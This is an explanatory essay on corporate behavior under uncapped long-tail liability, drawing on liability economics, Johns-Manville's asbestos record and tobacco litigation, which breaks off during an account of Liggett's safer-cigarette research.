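# Corporate behavior under uncapped long-tail liability in asbestos, tobacco and utility wildfires

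## What is uncapped long-tail liability, and how is it meant to make firms safer?

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. It is uncapped when no statute or contract limits the payment. It is long-tail when the harm appears many years after the conduct, or when it is very unlikely in any one year but very large if it happens. A company with uncapped long-tail liability may one day owe more than it is worth. Lawyers and economists have long argued that this prospect should make the company careful, since it can avoid liability by preventing the harm. Deterrence is the effect of expected liability on a firm's behavior before anyone is hurt. It is distinct from compensation, the money victims receive afterwards, and a legal system can do one well and the other badly.

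Three American industries have carried liability of this kind on a very large scale: asbestos, cigarettes and, in California, electric power.

Manufacturers and builders widely used asbestos, a fire-resistant mineral fiber, until the early 1970s, about when people who had breathed it began filing claims. Carroll, Hensler and colleagues (2005), in *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives*, counted about 730,000 claimants through 2002, whose claims had cost businesses and insurers more than $70 billion. Costs have kept growing, and in December 2025 AM Best's *Best's Special Report* estimated that insurers' net losses alone would eventually reach $100 billion.

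Smokers began suing cigarette makers in 1954, but the large bill came in 1998. That year the biggest companies settled with 46 states for about $206 billion over 25 years, on top of the roughly $40 billion they had already promised the other four.

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), California's largest utility, pleaded guilty to starting the Camp Fire of November 2018, which killed 85 people and destroyed nearly 14,000 homes (KQED, *PG&E Pleads Guilty to Involuntary Manslaughter in Deadly Camp Fire*). The company filed for bankruptcy in January 2019. Victims of that fire and others were seeking $36 billion (Hals, 2019, *Bankruptcy Judge Approves $13.5B PG&E Deal with California Wildfire Victims*). In June 2020 a judge confirmed a plan that set aside $25.5 billion for fires in 2015, 2017 and 2018. Of that, $13.5 billion was for victims, $11 billion for insurers that had already paid claims,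 and $1 billion for public agencies (KTVU, *Judge confirms PG&E bankruptcy exit plan including $25.5B for wildfire losses*).

### Two kinds of long tail

In asbestos and tobacco, the "tail" is the long delay between exposure and illness. The cancers usually appear decades after a person first breathes the dust or smoke, an interval doctors call latency. The insurance trade uses the word in this sense, as in Risk & Insurance's *P&C Insurers Face Mounting Asbestos Claims Despite Shrinking Reserves* (2025). If a factory exposes thousands of workers, some of them will almost certainly fall ill, but nobody can say in advance who, or when, or whether a court will accept proof of the cause. By the time they fall ill, most of the managers who saved money on ventilation will have retired.

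For wildfires, "long-tail" refers to the small probability of a very large loss. A power line that fails on a dry, windy day can burn a town by evening, and investigators can often trace the fire to a particular piece of equipment. PG&E filed for bankruptcy less than three months after the Camp Fire. But in most years a badly maintained line causes little fire damage, so neglecting it looks like a way to save money.

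### Negligence, strict liability and the argument for deterrence

Courts use two main liability rules. Under negligence, a firm pays only if the claimant proves that it took less than reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful. According to Steven Shavell's survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005), negligence is the usual rule, and American courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. California applies something close to strict liability to its utilities through a doctrine called inverse condemnation, which makes them pay for property damage from their equipment without proof of fault.

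The argument that liability makes firms safer compares a firm's costs with society's. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* the harm an accident does. The total cost to society is *x + p(x)h*. A strictly liable firm pays for its own care and for all the harm, so it bears the same cost and minimizes society's cost by minimizing its own. It keeps spending on care until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm, and no regulator has to tell it which precautions to take.

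A negligence rule leads firms to the same level of care in a different way. Suppose the court defines reasonable care as the spending that minimizes total cost. A firm that meets this standard owes nothing after an accident, so it has no reason to spend more. If it spends less, it bears all of the expected harm, which costs it more than it saves on care.

Negligence and strict liability do differ in how much dangerous business firms do. Under negligence, a careful firm pays for its precautions but not for the accidents that happen anyway, so its price is too low and it sells too much. Under strict liability, the price includes the cost of those accidents. For products such as cigarettes, which are deadly however carefully they are made, the quantity sold may matter more than any precaution.

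Under strict liability, a court need only measure the harm. Under negligence, it must also determine what precautions the firm should have taken and what the firm actually did, so the standard leaves out any precaution the court cannot observe. Research into a hazard is plausibly one of these, since a court has trouble faulting a company for not commissioning a study that nobody thought of.

Shavell shows that firms will take proper care even if nobody can sue them, provided customers know exactly how dangerous each firm's product is, because customers will pay less for a more dangerous one. But few asbestos workers or early smokers had this information, and the residents of Paradise, the town that the Camp Fire destroyed, had no say in how PG&E maintained its power lines.

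### A worked example

Suppose a firm can spend $300 million a year on a precaution that cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution reduces expected harm from $1 billion a year to $500 million, so it prevents more harm than it costs. Whether the firm buys it depends on how much of the prevented harm the firm would have had to pay for.

| What the firm faces | What the precaution saves the firm each year | Does it buy? |
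|---|---|---|
| It pays for all the harm, at once | 0.5% of $100 billion = $500 million | Yes |
| It has only $20 billion to lose | 0.5% of $20 billion = $100 million | No |
| It pays in full, but 30 years later, and discounts at 7% a year | $500 million ÷ 1.07³⁰ = about $66 million | No |
| It pays at once, but recovers 90% from customers | 10% of $500 million = $50 million | No |

Liability is equally severe and uncapped in all four rows. In three of them, a well-informed firm that weighs its own costs correctly would still decline the precaution, and by a wide margin. If each obstacle is considered alone, the precaution would pay for itself only if the firm had at least $60 billion to lose, the bill arrived within about seven and a half years, or shareholders bore at least 60% of the cost. Some of the obstacles also compound. For a firm with $20 billion to lose and a bill 30 years away,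 the precaution saves about $13 million a year. A company whose product causes a slow disease is in roughly that position.

The row on delay needs a caveat. If the harm is also 30 years off, as with asbestos, society might reasonably discount it too, and at 7% a year the precaution would not be worth buying for anyone. It is worth buying only if one discounts future illness at less than about 1.7% a year. Many people would use a rate that low because they think a death in 30 years is not much less bad than a death now, but the choice of rate is an ethical judgment.

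Firms everywhere pass expected liability on to customers through prices. In a competitive market, this pass-through doesn't weaken deterrence, because a firm that makes its product safer has lower costs than its rivals and can undercut them. But if a regulator lets a monopoly utility add the actual bill for a fire to customers' rates, the utility's shareholders lose little from the fire and so gain little from preventing it.

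### When the firm cannot pay

A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it might do. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986), someone with $30,000 treats an accident that does $100,000 of damage the same as one that does $30,000, because either way they lose everything. The paper also describes an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is considering building a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may build a plant that it should not build, and may then spend too little on running it safely. In the paper's formal analysis of strict liability, injurers with more assets take more care, and those with assets below a certain level take none.

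Liability can have a practical limit even when the law sets none. The Fire Victim Trust, created in PG&E's bankruptcy, made its last distribution in October 2026, bringing its total payments to 71.25% of what it had awarded.

Shavell argues that the problem is milder under negligence, and the worked example shows why. Under strict liability, the precaution only halves the firm's chance of losing everything, from 1% to 0.5%, so the firm buys it only if it has at least $60 billion to lose. Under negligence, a firm that has taken reasonable care owes nothing, so the precaution removes the exposure altogether and the firm buys it once it has $30 billion to lose. With $20 billion, the firm declines under either rule.

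This ranking assumes that care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) finds that when care costs money, the order reverses and strict liability produces more care than negligence. This is because a firm that spends money on precautions has less left for claimants to take, so part of the expense falls on them. Tree trimming and dust extraction are precautions that cost money. The basic result, that liability for harm beyond a firm's assets does not deter the firm, does not depend on which rule produces more care. Economists have since tested that result on real firms.

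A judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy liability insurance. If the person with $30,000 insures against the full $100,000, 70% of the premium covers losses that would otherwise have fallen on somebody else. A government can make insurance compulsory, so that the firm pays for the whole expected harm through its premium. This works well when the insurer can observe the firm's precautions and set the premium accordingly. When it cannot, compulsory insurance may make the firm less careful. Shavell gives the example of a utility worth $200 million that must carry a $1 billion policy. Once insured, the utility has no reason to pay for extra inspections or training that the insurer will never notice. Without insurance, it would have had its own $200 million at risk.

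### Liability or regulation

If liability gives firms too little incentive to take precautions, the state can order them to do so. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) lists four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether the firm or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Liability is the better choice on the first consideration when the firm knows more, while a firm's inability to pay or a low chance of suit favors regulation.

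A technical companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983), accounts for the chance that a firm escapes suit and for its inability to pay more than its assets. Without these limits, a firm would minimize *x + p(x)h*, where *x* is its spending on care, *p(x)* is the chance of an accident and *h* is the harm. With them, it minimizes *x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*, where *q* is the chance that a victim sues and *y* is the firm's assets. In the paper's numerical example, firms could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the regulator must set one standard for all of them because it cannot tell them apart. When firms have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of suit, liability alone does better than the standard alone, and the two together do better still. When firms have $60,000 in assets and face a 50% chance of suit, the standard does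 better than liability, and adding liability to it has no effect because no firm does more than the standard requires.

That last result implies that where liability is weak enough, a regulated firm will do what the rules demand and no more, and will change its safety spending when the rules change. Shavell expected liability to be weak for the kinds of harm at issue here. He named asbestos and nuclear accidents among the risks that can cause more harm than a firm's assets could cover, and added that disease is hard to trace to its source and may appear only after a long time.

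Schlanger points out in *Second Best Damage Action Deterrence* that potential defendants can reduce their exposure to liability in several ways, though scholars had focused mostly on one, taking more care. Some of the alternatives are harmless, but others are forms of misdeterrence, in which fear of liability leads a firm to do something less safe. For instance, a company may decide not to study a danger because its findings would be evidence against it. Punitive damages, which a court can add to compensation for the victim's loss in order to punish or deter, can encourage both care and misdeterrence. They raise the cost of ignoring a known danger, which gives a firm a reason to address the dangers it knows about but can also give it a reason to avoid learning of others.

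### How to tell whether liability worked

Safety investment is the money, time or sales a firm gives up to make harm less likely or less severe. Whether a firm invested in safety is, by itself, weak evidence of how liability affected it. Interpreting that evidence requires first answering three questions, which apply equally to asbestos, tobacco and PG&E.

Liability deters a firm by making it expect to pay for the harm it causes, so it cannot deter a firm that has no idea its product kills people. In Shavell's model, firms take less care when they have few assets to lose or are unlikely to be sued, and even less when they also underestimate the risk. If managers did not know of the danger, their inaction does not show that the threat of lawsuits fails to deter.

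Liability can influence a firm's managers only if they expect the firm to pay and believe that the amount depends on what they do. Insurance purchases, financial reserves and lawyers' memos are better evidence of whether they expected to pay than the size of the eventual bill, which the firm may not have foreseen. Writing about the later asbestos lawsuits, which spread to companies far from the asbestos business, Carroll and colleagues argue that executives have no reason to change their behavior if they think it has little to do with the verdicts.

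The hardest of the three questions is whether safety spending changed with liability exposure rather than with regulation, technology or demand. A cigarette company may sell a filtered brand because smokers want one. A utility may trim more trees because its regulator ordered it to, or because new technology has made inspecting lines cheaper. The most persuasive evidence is a change in a firm's safety spending after a change in exposure alone, such as a court ruling that widens liability while the safety rules stay the same. The three answers also help distinguish kinds of failure. If a firm knew of the danger and expected to pay but still did nothing, that is evidence against deterrence. A firm that did not expect to pay, despite knowing of the danger, is evidence that the threat of liability never reached it, which calls for a different remedy.

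Even good answers to all three questions cannot show how often liability prevents harm, because asbestos, tobacco and PG&E are famous for harm that happened. Where fear of a lawsuit led a company to drop a product or rebuild a power line in time, there was no disaster, no trial and usually no archive of internal documents.

Studying only disasters can greatly understate how often liability leads firms to take precautions. In the worked example, liability leads 100 of 200 firms to buy the precaution. Over 20 years, one would expect about 10 disasters among those firms and about 20 among the other 100. Someone who studied only the disasters would find that liability had led the firm to buy the precaution in a third of cases, when the true figure across all firms is half. If the precaution removed the danger completely, they would find no such cases and might conclude that liability never works.

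Cases chosen this way can still refute the claim that uncapped liability is always enough, because that takes only one clear instance of a firm that knew of the danger, expected to pay and did not act. Documents disclosed in lawsuits can also show which obstacle was responsible. A single firm's spending before and after its exposure to liability changed is informative too, however the firm came to notice. But estimating how often liability succeeds requires samples that include firms where nothing went wrong.

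## Did asbestos makers protect workers better because they might be sued?

Johns-Manville was the largest American asbestos company for most of the twentieth century. It mined asbestos in Quebec, and by 1934 it made some 1,400 products, most of them containing the fiber. Lawsuits in the early 1930s led the company to take some precautions against dust, but also to look for cheaper ways to limit what it would have to pay. It relied mainly on those cheaper methods for the next thirty years.

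Lawyers for sick workers later obtained many of Johns-Manville's internal papers. A California judge reviewed a large set of them in 2008, in Alameda County Superior Court's *Order re Met Life's Motion for Judgment and Proposed Statement of Decision*. Henry Plooy, who had worked at a Johns-Manville pipe plant from 1959 to 1963, was diagnosed in 2007 with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. He sued Metropolitan Life, an insurer that had advised the company on dust. Johns-Manville had gone bankrupt decades earlier and was not a party, but the insurer had its own reasons to defend Johns-Manville's record and gave the judge the company's dust-control documents.

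### What Johns-Manville knew

In 1918 a medical journal reported X-ray changes in 15 people who had worked around asbestos, and soon afterwards American and Canadian life insurers began refusing to cover asbestos workers, according to *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States*. During the 1920s British doctors described and named asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs that can disable or kill. A foreman in the weaving department of a Massachusetts plant filed the first official American compensation claim in 1927.

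Johns-Manville soon had evidence from its own factories. Metropolitan Life's staff examined 126 workers at five American asbestos plants, including Johns-Manville's main factory at Manville, New Jersey. In March 1931 they reported that 67 had asbestosis and classed another 39 as doubtful. Nine of the cases came from spinning rooms, where the air at most of the plants held fewer than 5 million dust particles per cubic foot, a level California later permitted. In 1932 Johns-Manville examined all 1,140 employees at Manville and found dust disease in 327 of them, or 29%. That survey was thorough, with work histories, physical examinations and chest X-rays, according to *An early study of pulmonary asbestosis among manufacturing workers* (1997), which reconstructs it.

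Evidence linking asbestos to cancer came later. In 1943 Leroy Gardner, head of the Saranac Laboratory in New York State, told the company's general counsel, Vandiver Brown, that confidential animal experiments had given suggestive but inconclusive signs of a link. Gardner asked to repeat the experiments, and in 1946 he asked to see the company's X-rays because doctors had by then reported 23 people with both asbestosis and lung cancer. The court found no evidence that the company agreed to either request before Gardner died that year. By the mid-1950s the company knew that most medical opinion accepted the link. Researchers established the link with mesothelioma only in the 1960s.

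By 1935, Johns-Manville knew that its dust caused a serious lung disease in a large share of its workers, but it did not know how many people would die of cancer.

### The first lawsuits

Anna Pirskowski filed the first American injury suit over asbestos in 1929, against Johns-Manville, according to the podcast *Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making*. The podcast is openly hostile to the industry, but papers in the California case confirm that the company faced suits at Manville by 1932. In 1933 it paid $30,000, or about $2,700 each, to settle with eleven workers who had complained that it gave them no ventilation or safety equipment. The terms were confidential, and the workers' lawyer, Samuel Greenstone, promised never to help bring another case against the company.

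Greenstone's promise reduced only the chance of a suit. Unlike ventilation, it did not remove any dust, so it did not reduce the chance of harm in Shavell's model.

Even so, the suits led to some precautions. A company memo of November 1932 made plant managers responsible for requesting dust-control equipment, and Alameda County Superior Court attributed this concern to the lawsuits at Manville. The lawsuits also led the company to consider medical examinations. This is about as close as the asbestos record comes to showing deterrence, and the effect was modest. An expert witness for the insurer conceded that dust in Johns-Manville's plants was consistently excessive through the 1950s.

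Executives also thought about how precautions would look in court. At a January 1934 meeting, Johns-Manville and its competitor Raybestos-Manhattan discussed hiring an outside expert who could testify that he had recommended dust controls and that the companies had followed his advice. The negligence rule encourages such planning, but it also gives firms a stake in what counts as reasonable care.

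By then a much bigger wave of lawsuits was under way over silicosis, the lung disease caused by silica dust. Metropolitan Life estimated in 1935 that workers had sued for well over $100 million. That January about 250 people from more than 50 industries met in Pittsburgh to discuss how to respond. They wanted states to bring dust diseases under workers' compensation, which would take the claims away from juries. They also planned a foundation to set dust standards, and Brown was on its organizing committee. A company that met the standards would have a defense against injury suits.

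### Controlling the research

Lawsuits also affected what the industry published. Anthony Lanza, the Metropolitan Life doctor in charge of the five-plant study, wrote to the Saranac Laboratory that his asbestos material could not be published, and blamed the "plague of damage suits" that had frightened employers. Metropolitan Life had also found considerable asbestosis in a study of Quebec miners and mill workers, but never published it. Lanza later wrote several times that miners did not get the disease.

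When Lanza prepared the five-plant study for publication in late 1934, he sent the proofs to Brown, who passed them to George Hobart, the company's outside counsel in asbestos cases.

Hobart reminded Brown that Johns-Manville had been telling New Jersey legislators that asbestosis was quite different from silicosis. An official report to the same effect, he noted, would help if the company chose to oppose a bill making asbestosis compensable. He objected to a passage suggesting that asbestos might cause lung disease more readily than silica. The study appeared in January 1935 without that passage and with a restored sentence describing asbestosis as the milder disease. The company had offered no scientific reason for the changes.

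Later that year Brown wrote to Sumner Simpson, the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, "Our interests are best served by having asbestosis receive the minimum of publicity." *Coping with Insidious Injuries* (Calhoun and Hiller, 1988) quotes this letter and others from the same correspondence. Brown and Simpson repeatedly kept adverse findings out of the trade journal *Asbestos*. In 1936 they organized joint funding for research at Saranac, under an agreement that let the funders decide whether and in what form to publish the results.

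Fear of lawsuits was one motive for all this, which makes the episode an early case of misdeterrence, but the company had other motives too. In a 1949 memo, its medical director, Kenneth Smith, wrote that leaving an older worker uninformed and in the dust would let the company keep using his experience. In 1963 managers worried that telling 25 employees at once that they were sick might cause a panic.

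### Why the expected payment stayed low

Under workers' compensation, an injured employee is paid without having to prove fault and in return loses the right to sue the employer. In 1931, Lanza called it "the only protection which the industry has" against lawyers working up claims. In theory, such a system could deter employers in the same way as strict liability, but its actual effect depends on how many sick workers claim and how much they get.

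According to White's *Asbestos and the Future of Mass Torts*, asbestos producers supported the new state programs but lobbied for low payments and strict eligibility rules. Some states counted the deadline for claims from the date of exposure, so a worker whose lungs failed 20 years later was too late to file. Workers also had to know what was wrong with them, and Johns-Manville's doctors generally did not tell them. In his 1949 study of 708 Canadian workers, Smith classed four as having essentially normal lungs. When he published the study six years later, he reported that 649 had normal X-rays.

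The company estimated its liability. Smith explained in 1963 that he reviewed the X-rays at one plant partly to gauge disease but, more importantly, to forecast compensation costs. At a 1958 conference on suspected cases, one official said, "We can put Transite Pipe out of business from this list alone." (Transite was the company's asbestos-cement pipe.) Smith also tried to use the prospect of claims to improve conditions. He proposed that his doctors warn a plant manager that they would have to restrict a sick man's work, and spell out the expense and trouble this would cause. The judge concluded that the plan either never went into effect or achieved very little. Plants also had to pay for any dust survey they requested from the company's own specialists, which gave managers a reason not to ask.

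In 1969 Johns-Manville paid nearly $1 million in compensation to 285 employees with severe asbestosis, or about $3,500 each. Its sales had reached $40 million a year by 1925.

Not every company kept quiet under these laws. Charles Roemer, a former employee of the asbestos firm Unarco, testified about a meeting in the early 1940s at which one of the Brown brothers called Unarco's managers fools for notifying employees who had asbestosis. Roemer recalled asking whether Johns-Manville would let such men work until they dropped dead, and Brown answering yes, because it saved a lot of money. The testimony, published by the plaintiffs' law firm Baron & Budd, is one man's memory of a conversation long before. If it is accurate, a company could behave better than Johns-Manville did under the same laws.

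Compensation laws did not cover people who worked with asbestos products for employers other than the manufacturer, such as insulators and shipyard workers. They could sue the manufacturer, but until the 1960s they had to prove negligence, and few tried. Epstein, in *Manville* (1982), looked for cases from the 1940s that should have alerted an asbestos supplier and found only three that came close. One involved an asbestos employer that had opted out of the compensation system, and the other two a cleaning solvent.

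Insurance prices are good evidence of how much anyone expected to pay for liability. Epstein notes that insurers in the 1940s considered product liability so minor a risk that they did not price it separately and often gave the coverage away to win other business. Life insurers had by then been turning down asbestos workers for about twenty years. The insurance industry knew that these workers died early, but it did not expect their deaths to cost the manufacturers much.

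Delay shrank the expected payment further. White puts the usual gap between exposure and diagnosis at 20 to 40 years. In 1981 the average claim against Johns-Manville cost the company $16,000 in payment and $23,400 in defense, or $39,400 in total, by Calhoun and Hiller's figures. For a manager in 1941 who foresaw exactly such a claim 40 years off, that total would have been worth about $2,600 discounted at 7% a year, or about $12,000 at 3%. If the manager gave the claim a one-in-ten chance of arising, the figure drops to between $260 and $1,200 per victim.

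### From warning labels to *Borel*

In 1964 Irving Selikoff and colleagues at Mount Sinai published research on insulation workers. The industry did not control this research. One of Selikoff's studies followed 370 men who had belonged to the insulators' union in 1942. Between 1963 and 1968, 113 of them died, compared with about 60 expected deaths, and 28 died of lung cancer, compared with between two and three expected.

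Johns-Manville and other producers first put warnings on asbestos insulation in 1964 and on sacks of raw fiber in 1969. White attributes the labels to product liability law, which was then moving from negligence toward strict liability. Epstein credits Selikoff's first study, and Calhoun and Hiller also think Johns-Manville was reacting to public knowledge of the danger. The timing fits Epstein's explanation better, since the legal treatise that courts later relied on for strict liability did not appear until 1965. The labels were a cheap precaution that came about thirty years after Johns-Manville learned of asbestosis, and they did not mention that the disease could kill.

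Clarence Borel started work as an insulator in Texas in 1936. He blew dust out of his nostrils by the handful at the end of the day, and he and his colleagues believed it dissolved in the lungs. Doctors diagnosed him with asbestosis in 1969 and mesothelioma in 1970, and he died before his case reached trial. Because he had never worked for the manufacturers he sued, workers' compensation law did not shield them from his suit. A jury found them strictly liable, and in September 1973 a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation*.

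Judge John Minor Wisdom held that a manufacturer must know its product as well as an expert would, keep up with the research on it, test it and warn the people who use it. ELR's digest of *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Prods. Corp* (1973) notes that the companies had neither tested their products nor used research that had been public for over 30 years. An insulator no longer had to prove carelessness, only that the product was unreasonably dangerous without an adequate warning. Because companies had a duty to test, they in principle gained nothing by avoiding research.

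About 25,000 more product suits followed over the next decade. They became easier to win after 1977, when a lawyer found the Simpson letters, which undercut the companies' claim that nobody had known enough to issue warnings before 1964. New suits against Johns-Manville rose from 159 in 1976 to 792 in 1978, and by 1982 the company was receiving about 500 a month. It again sought the protection that workers' compensation had given it in the 1930s, helping to draft two bills in Congress that would have replaced lawsuits with standard payments. Under the first, each firm would have paid according to its sales 15 years earlier, so making cleaner products would not have reduced its payments. Neither bill reached a vote, and the company filed for bankruptcy in August 1982.

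Other companies took its place as defendants. White reports that the number of firms sued rose from 300 in 1982 to 6,000 in 2001, by which time 600,000 people had filed claims and the cost had reached $54 billion. Average trial awards grew from $675,000 in 1990–91 to about $3 million in 2000–03. Studies she cites estimate that two-thirds to nine-tenths of claimants had no impairment. Liability on that scale gave firms a strong reason to avoid asbestos but only a weak one to handle it more carefully, because what a company paid depended less and less on how it had behaved.

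### Could anyone have been deterred in the 1940s?

Epstein, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks the threat of lawsuits did not make asbestos makers protect workers better, because the companies faced "no discernible risk of tort liability" until the 1960s. He accepts that firms take expected liability into account, and believes that if asbestos companies had foreseen the law of the 1970s, they would have set money aside and there would have been fewer victims. But *Borel*, decided in 1973, applied a new rule to products sold decades earlier, so it could not have affected how companies behaved when they sold them.

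On the medical evidence, he argues that experts of the time believed in a safe level of dust. A large government study of textile workers concluded in 1938 that new cases of asbestosis would probably stop if factories kept dust below 5 million particles per cubic foot. A 1945 survey of Navy shipyards found three cases among pipe coverers and concluded that the work was relatively safe. Selikoff later pointed out that 95% of the men in that survey had been in the trade for less than ten years. Most cases take longer than that to show, so the delay misled the researchers as well as the companies.

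New Jersey's highest court went further than *Borel* in 1982. It held that asbestos companies could not defend themselves by showing that a hazard was undiscoverable when they sold the product, according to ELR's *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Prods. Corp* (1982). Liability for an undiscoverable danger cannot make a firm guard against that danger, though it might encourage research in general. Later opinion held that the decision went too far, according to an account from New Jersey Courts.

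Writers who rely on the companies' own papers, such as Paul Brodeur and Barry Castleman, argue instead that the firms foresaw the liability and hid the danger to avoid it. *The Asbestos Litigation Master Narrative* (2012), an article in a business history journal, is skeptical of this account, which it finds on hundreds of plaintiffs' law firm websites, and emphasizes building codes and engineering standards instead. Codes did contribute to demand, since some required asbestos insulation. But the companies' letters are real, regardless of who benefits from quoting them.

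The letters seriously weaken Epstein's medical argument. He wrote that all the relevant information was public, yet Metropolitan Life had withheld the Quebec study and edited the five-plant study at Johns-Manville's request. As evidence that scientists were optimistic in the 1930s, he cites Lanza, who had made those edits a year earlier. The unpublished version of the five-plant study had found asbestosis at dust levels below the supposedly safe limit.

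His legal argument is stronger, but only for part of the liability. Johns-Manville clearly foresaw suits by its own employees, because it settled some in 1933 and joined the campaign to replace them with workers' compensation. Nothing in the papers shows that it expected to owe money to men like Borel, who worked for other firms. But the company probably helped cause the lack of suits by such men. An insulator who believed that dust dissolved in the lungs had no reason to sue, and Johns-Manville had worked to keep people from learning otherwise.

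Calhoun and Hiller take a position between the two. They accept that executives concealed what they knew and credit lawsuits with forcing the company to pay anything. But they doubt that lawsuits can prevent diseases this slow. None of the senior executives behind the original concealment lived to face its consequences. They argue that, on purely economic grounds, another company in the same position would still do well to hide the problem for as long as possible and then fight every case. The threat of suits also gives managers another reason to withhold information. Calhoun and Hiller would put more effort into collecting and publishing data on hazards, and into rewarding managers who disclose them early.

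The record from 1931 to 1935 supports the claim that fear of lawsuits encouraged concealment, but it doesn't show that the industry would have been open if nobody could sue. European producers faced far fewer lawsuits, yet White finds that asbestos exposure was even higher in Europe than in the United States.

### Why asbestos use fell after 1973

American companies eventually gave up asbestos. The tonnage figures below come from *Asbestos and disease* (2024), and most of the legal history comes from White.

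| Year | US use (tons) | Lawsuits | Federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | about 800,000 | *Borel* decided | Workplace limit of 5 fibers per cubic centimeter of air; ban on spraying asbestos |
| 1983 | 217,000 | About 25,000 product suits since *Borel* | Limit cut to 2 fibers in 1976 and 0.5 in 1983 |
| 1993 | 32,000 | Claims still growing | Court overturned a general ban in 1991 |
| 2003 | 4,600 | More than 600,000 claimants | No general ban |
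| 2022 | 290 | Litigation continuing | No general ban |

The first workplace limits and *Borel* came within about two years of each other, so the date when asbestos consumption peaked doesn't show which did more to reduce it. White concedes this but thinks lawsuits did more to drive asbestos from the market. The early limits were loose. At 2 fibers per cubic centimeter of air, a worker could breathe in 10 million fibers during an eight-hour day. Regulators achieved little else in the 1970s, while lawsuits multiplied and consumption fell sharply.

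Substitutes alone do not explain the timing. Safer materials had existed for many uses since the 1930s, yet American asbestos consumption rose sevenfold between 1932 and 1951. Substitutes made it cheaper to abandon asbestos once companies had another reason to do so.

Britain is a problem for White's explanation. *Asbestos Consumption and Malignant Mesothelioma Mortality Trends in the Major User Countries* compares total asbestos use in 1973–1992 with the previous twenty years. Use fell by 58% in the United States and 56% in Britain, but only 5% in France. Yet White reports that in 1986 Britain had four times as many mesothelioma cases per person as the United States and only a fifth as many legal claims. British use fell about as much with far less litigation, so a country evidently did not need American-style lawsuits to cut back. Twenty-year totals are crude, though, and could hide an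 earlier or faster fall in one of the two countries.

Johns-Manville's behavior also fits the lawsuit explanation poorly. It faced more suits than any other company, but asbestos remained a major ingredient in most of its main products well into the litigation, and it didn't start phasing asbestos out rapidly until the mid-1980s. One reason may be that most of its liability came from products it had already sold, and stopping sales would not have reduced that liability.

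The case that lawsuits made a difference is stronger for the later decline in asbestos use. From 1983 to 2022, American use fell by more than 99% without a general ban. The dust limits made asbestos more expensive to handle but did not forbid it. Joseph LaDou, a physician quoted in *A Worn-Out Welcome* (2010), gives trial lawyers and insurers more credit than he gives regulators.

Insurers probably mattered because their decisions affected companies immediately, while lawsuits could take decades to arrive. In 1976 Johns-Manville's insurers refused to renew its coverage, saying they could not estimate its future claims. By 2010 most insurers would not cover a project that contained any asbestos, so a builder who might have ignored a lawsuit 30 years away still had to worry about getting insurance that year.

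## Did the threat of lawsuits lead tobacco companies to make safer cigarettes?

Unlike asbestos makers, who could plausibly say that they never expected insulators to sue them, cigarette makers had reason to expect lawsuits early on. Smokers began suing in 1954, a year after researchers reported that condensed cigarette smoke caused tumors on the skin of mice, and for the next four decades the companies faced the threat of claims that might ruin them. Several of them spent money on safer cigarettes, but their lawyers came to see selling one as a legal danger, because it would suggest that the old ones were unsafe and that the company could have replaced them sooner.

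Much of the evidence comes from internal documents that the companies had to release in lawsuits and under their 1998 settlement with the states. In *Pure Smoke* (2005), Daniel Givelber, a law professor at Northeastern University, used these documents to investigate whether fear of liability had made cigarettes more dangerous. He concluded that it had encouraged decades of obfuscation but had probably not made the product worse.

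### A large threat and very few payments

Smokers had good legal grounds to sue by the early 1960s. In *Pritchard v. Liggett & Myers* (1961), a federal appeals court accepted that a cigarette company could be negligent for failing to test its product and warn of the dangers. In 1963 Florida's highest court held that a company broke an implied promise to its customers by selling cigarettes that caused cancer, even if it could not have known they did. The companies still won both cases by persuading juries on the facts, and for about forty years they paid smokers almost nothing. By 2005 only seven plaintiffs had collected money, a total of about $115 million.

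The companies first argued that nobody had proved smoking caused disease. In a joint 1954 advertisement, the "Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers," they said they believed their products were not injurious to health and promised to support research. In court they attacked epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, as mere statistics. This defense still worked in December 1985, when a California jury found for R.J. Reynolds in the *Galbraith* case. Interviews with the jurors indicated that the defense had persuaded them the link was unproven. Earlier in 1985, Reynolds's law firm, Jones Day, had concluded from research on potential jurors that no evidence would convince them smoking was harmless, and had recommended casting doubt on the proof of harm instead.

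The companies also told juries that smokers had knowingly chosen the risk, even though they claimed that they could not have known the dangers of smoking themselves. After Congress required warnings on cigarette packs in the 1960s, the companies could say that anyone who ignored the government's warning would have ignored theirs too. The 1965 legal treatise that opened the way to strict liability for asbestos also helped them, because it specifically exempted cigarettes as dangerous by nature rather than defective.

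When neither argument was enough, the tobacco companies relied on money, fighting every suit as thoroughly as they could and knowing that few plaintiffs could afford to keep up. In *Haines v. Liggett Group*, a federal judge reviewed 1,500 confidential industry documents in 1992 and found evidence of fraud. An appeals court vacated the ruling on procedural grounds, and the plaintiff's lawyers, who had run up millions in fees, could not afford to go on.

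The companies could expect to pay very little as long as these defenses held, but they might owe more than they were worth if the defenses failed. They therefore had a strong reason to protect the defenses, and a safer cigarette threatened the first two.

### Liggett's palladium cigarette

Liggett & Myers, the smallest of the major companies, looked for a safer cigarette in a program later called Project XA. In 1954 it hired the research firm Arthur D. Little to find out which part of the smoke caused the tumors in mice and whether it could be removed. The researchers painted condensed smoke onto the backs of specially bred mice and traced most of the tumor-causing activity to polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, compounds that form when tobacco burns. Then they added several hundred materials to tobacco and burned the mixtures, looking for one that would reduce these compounds.

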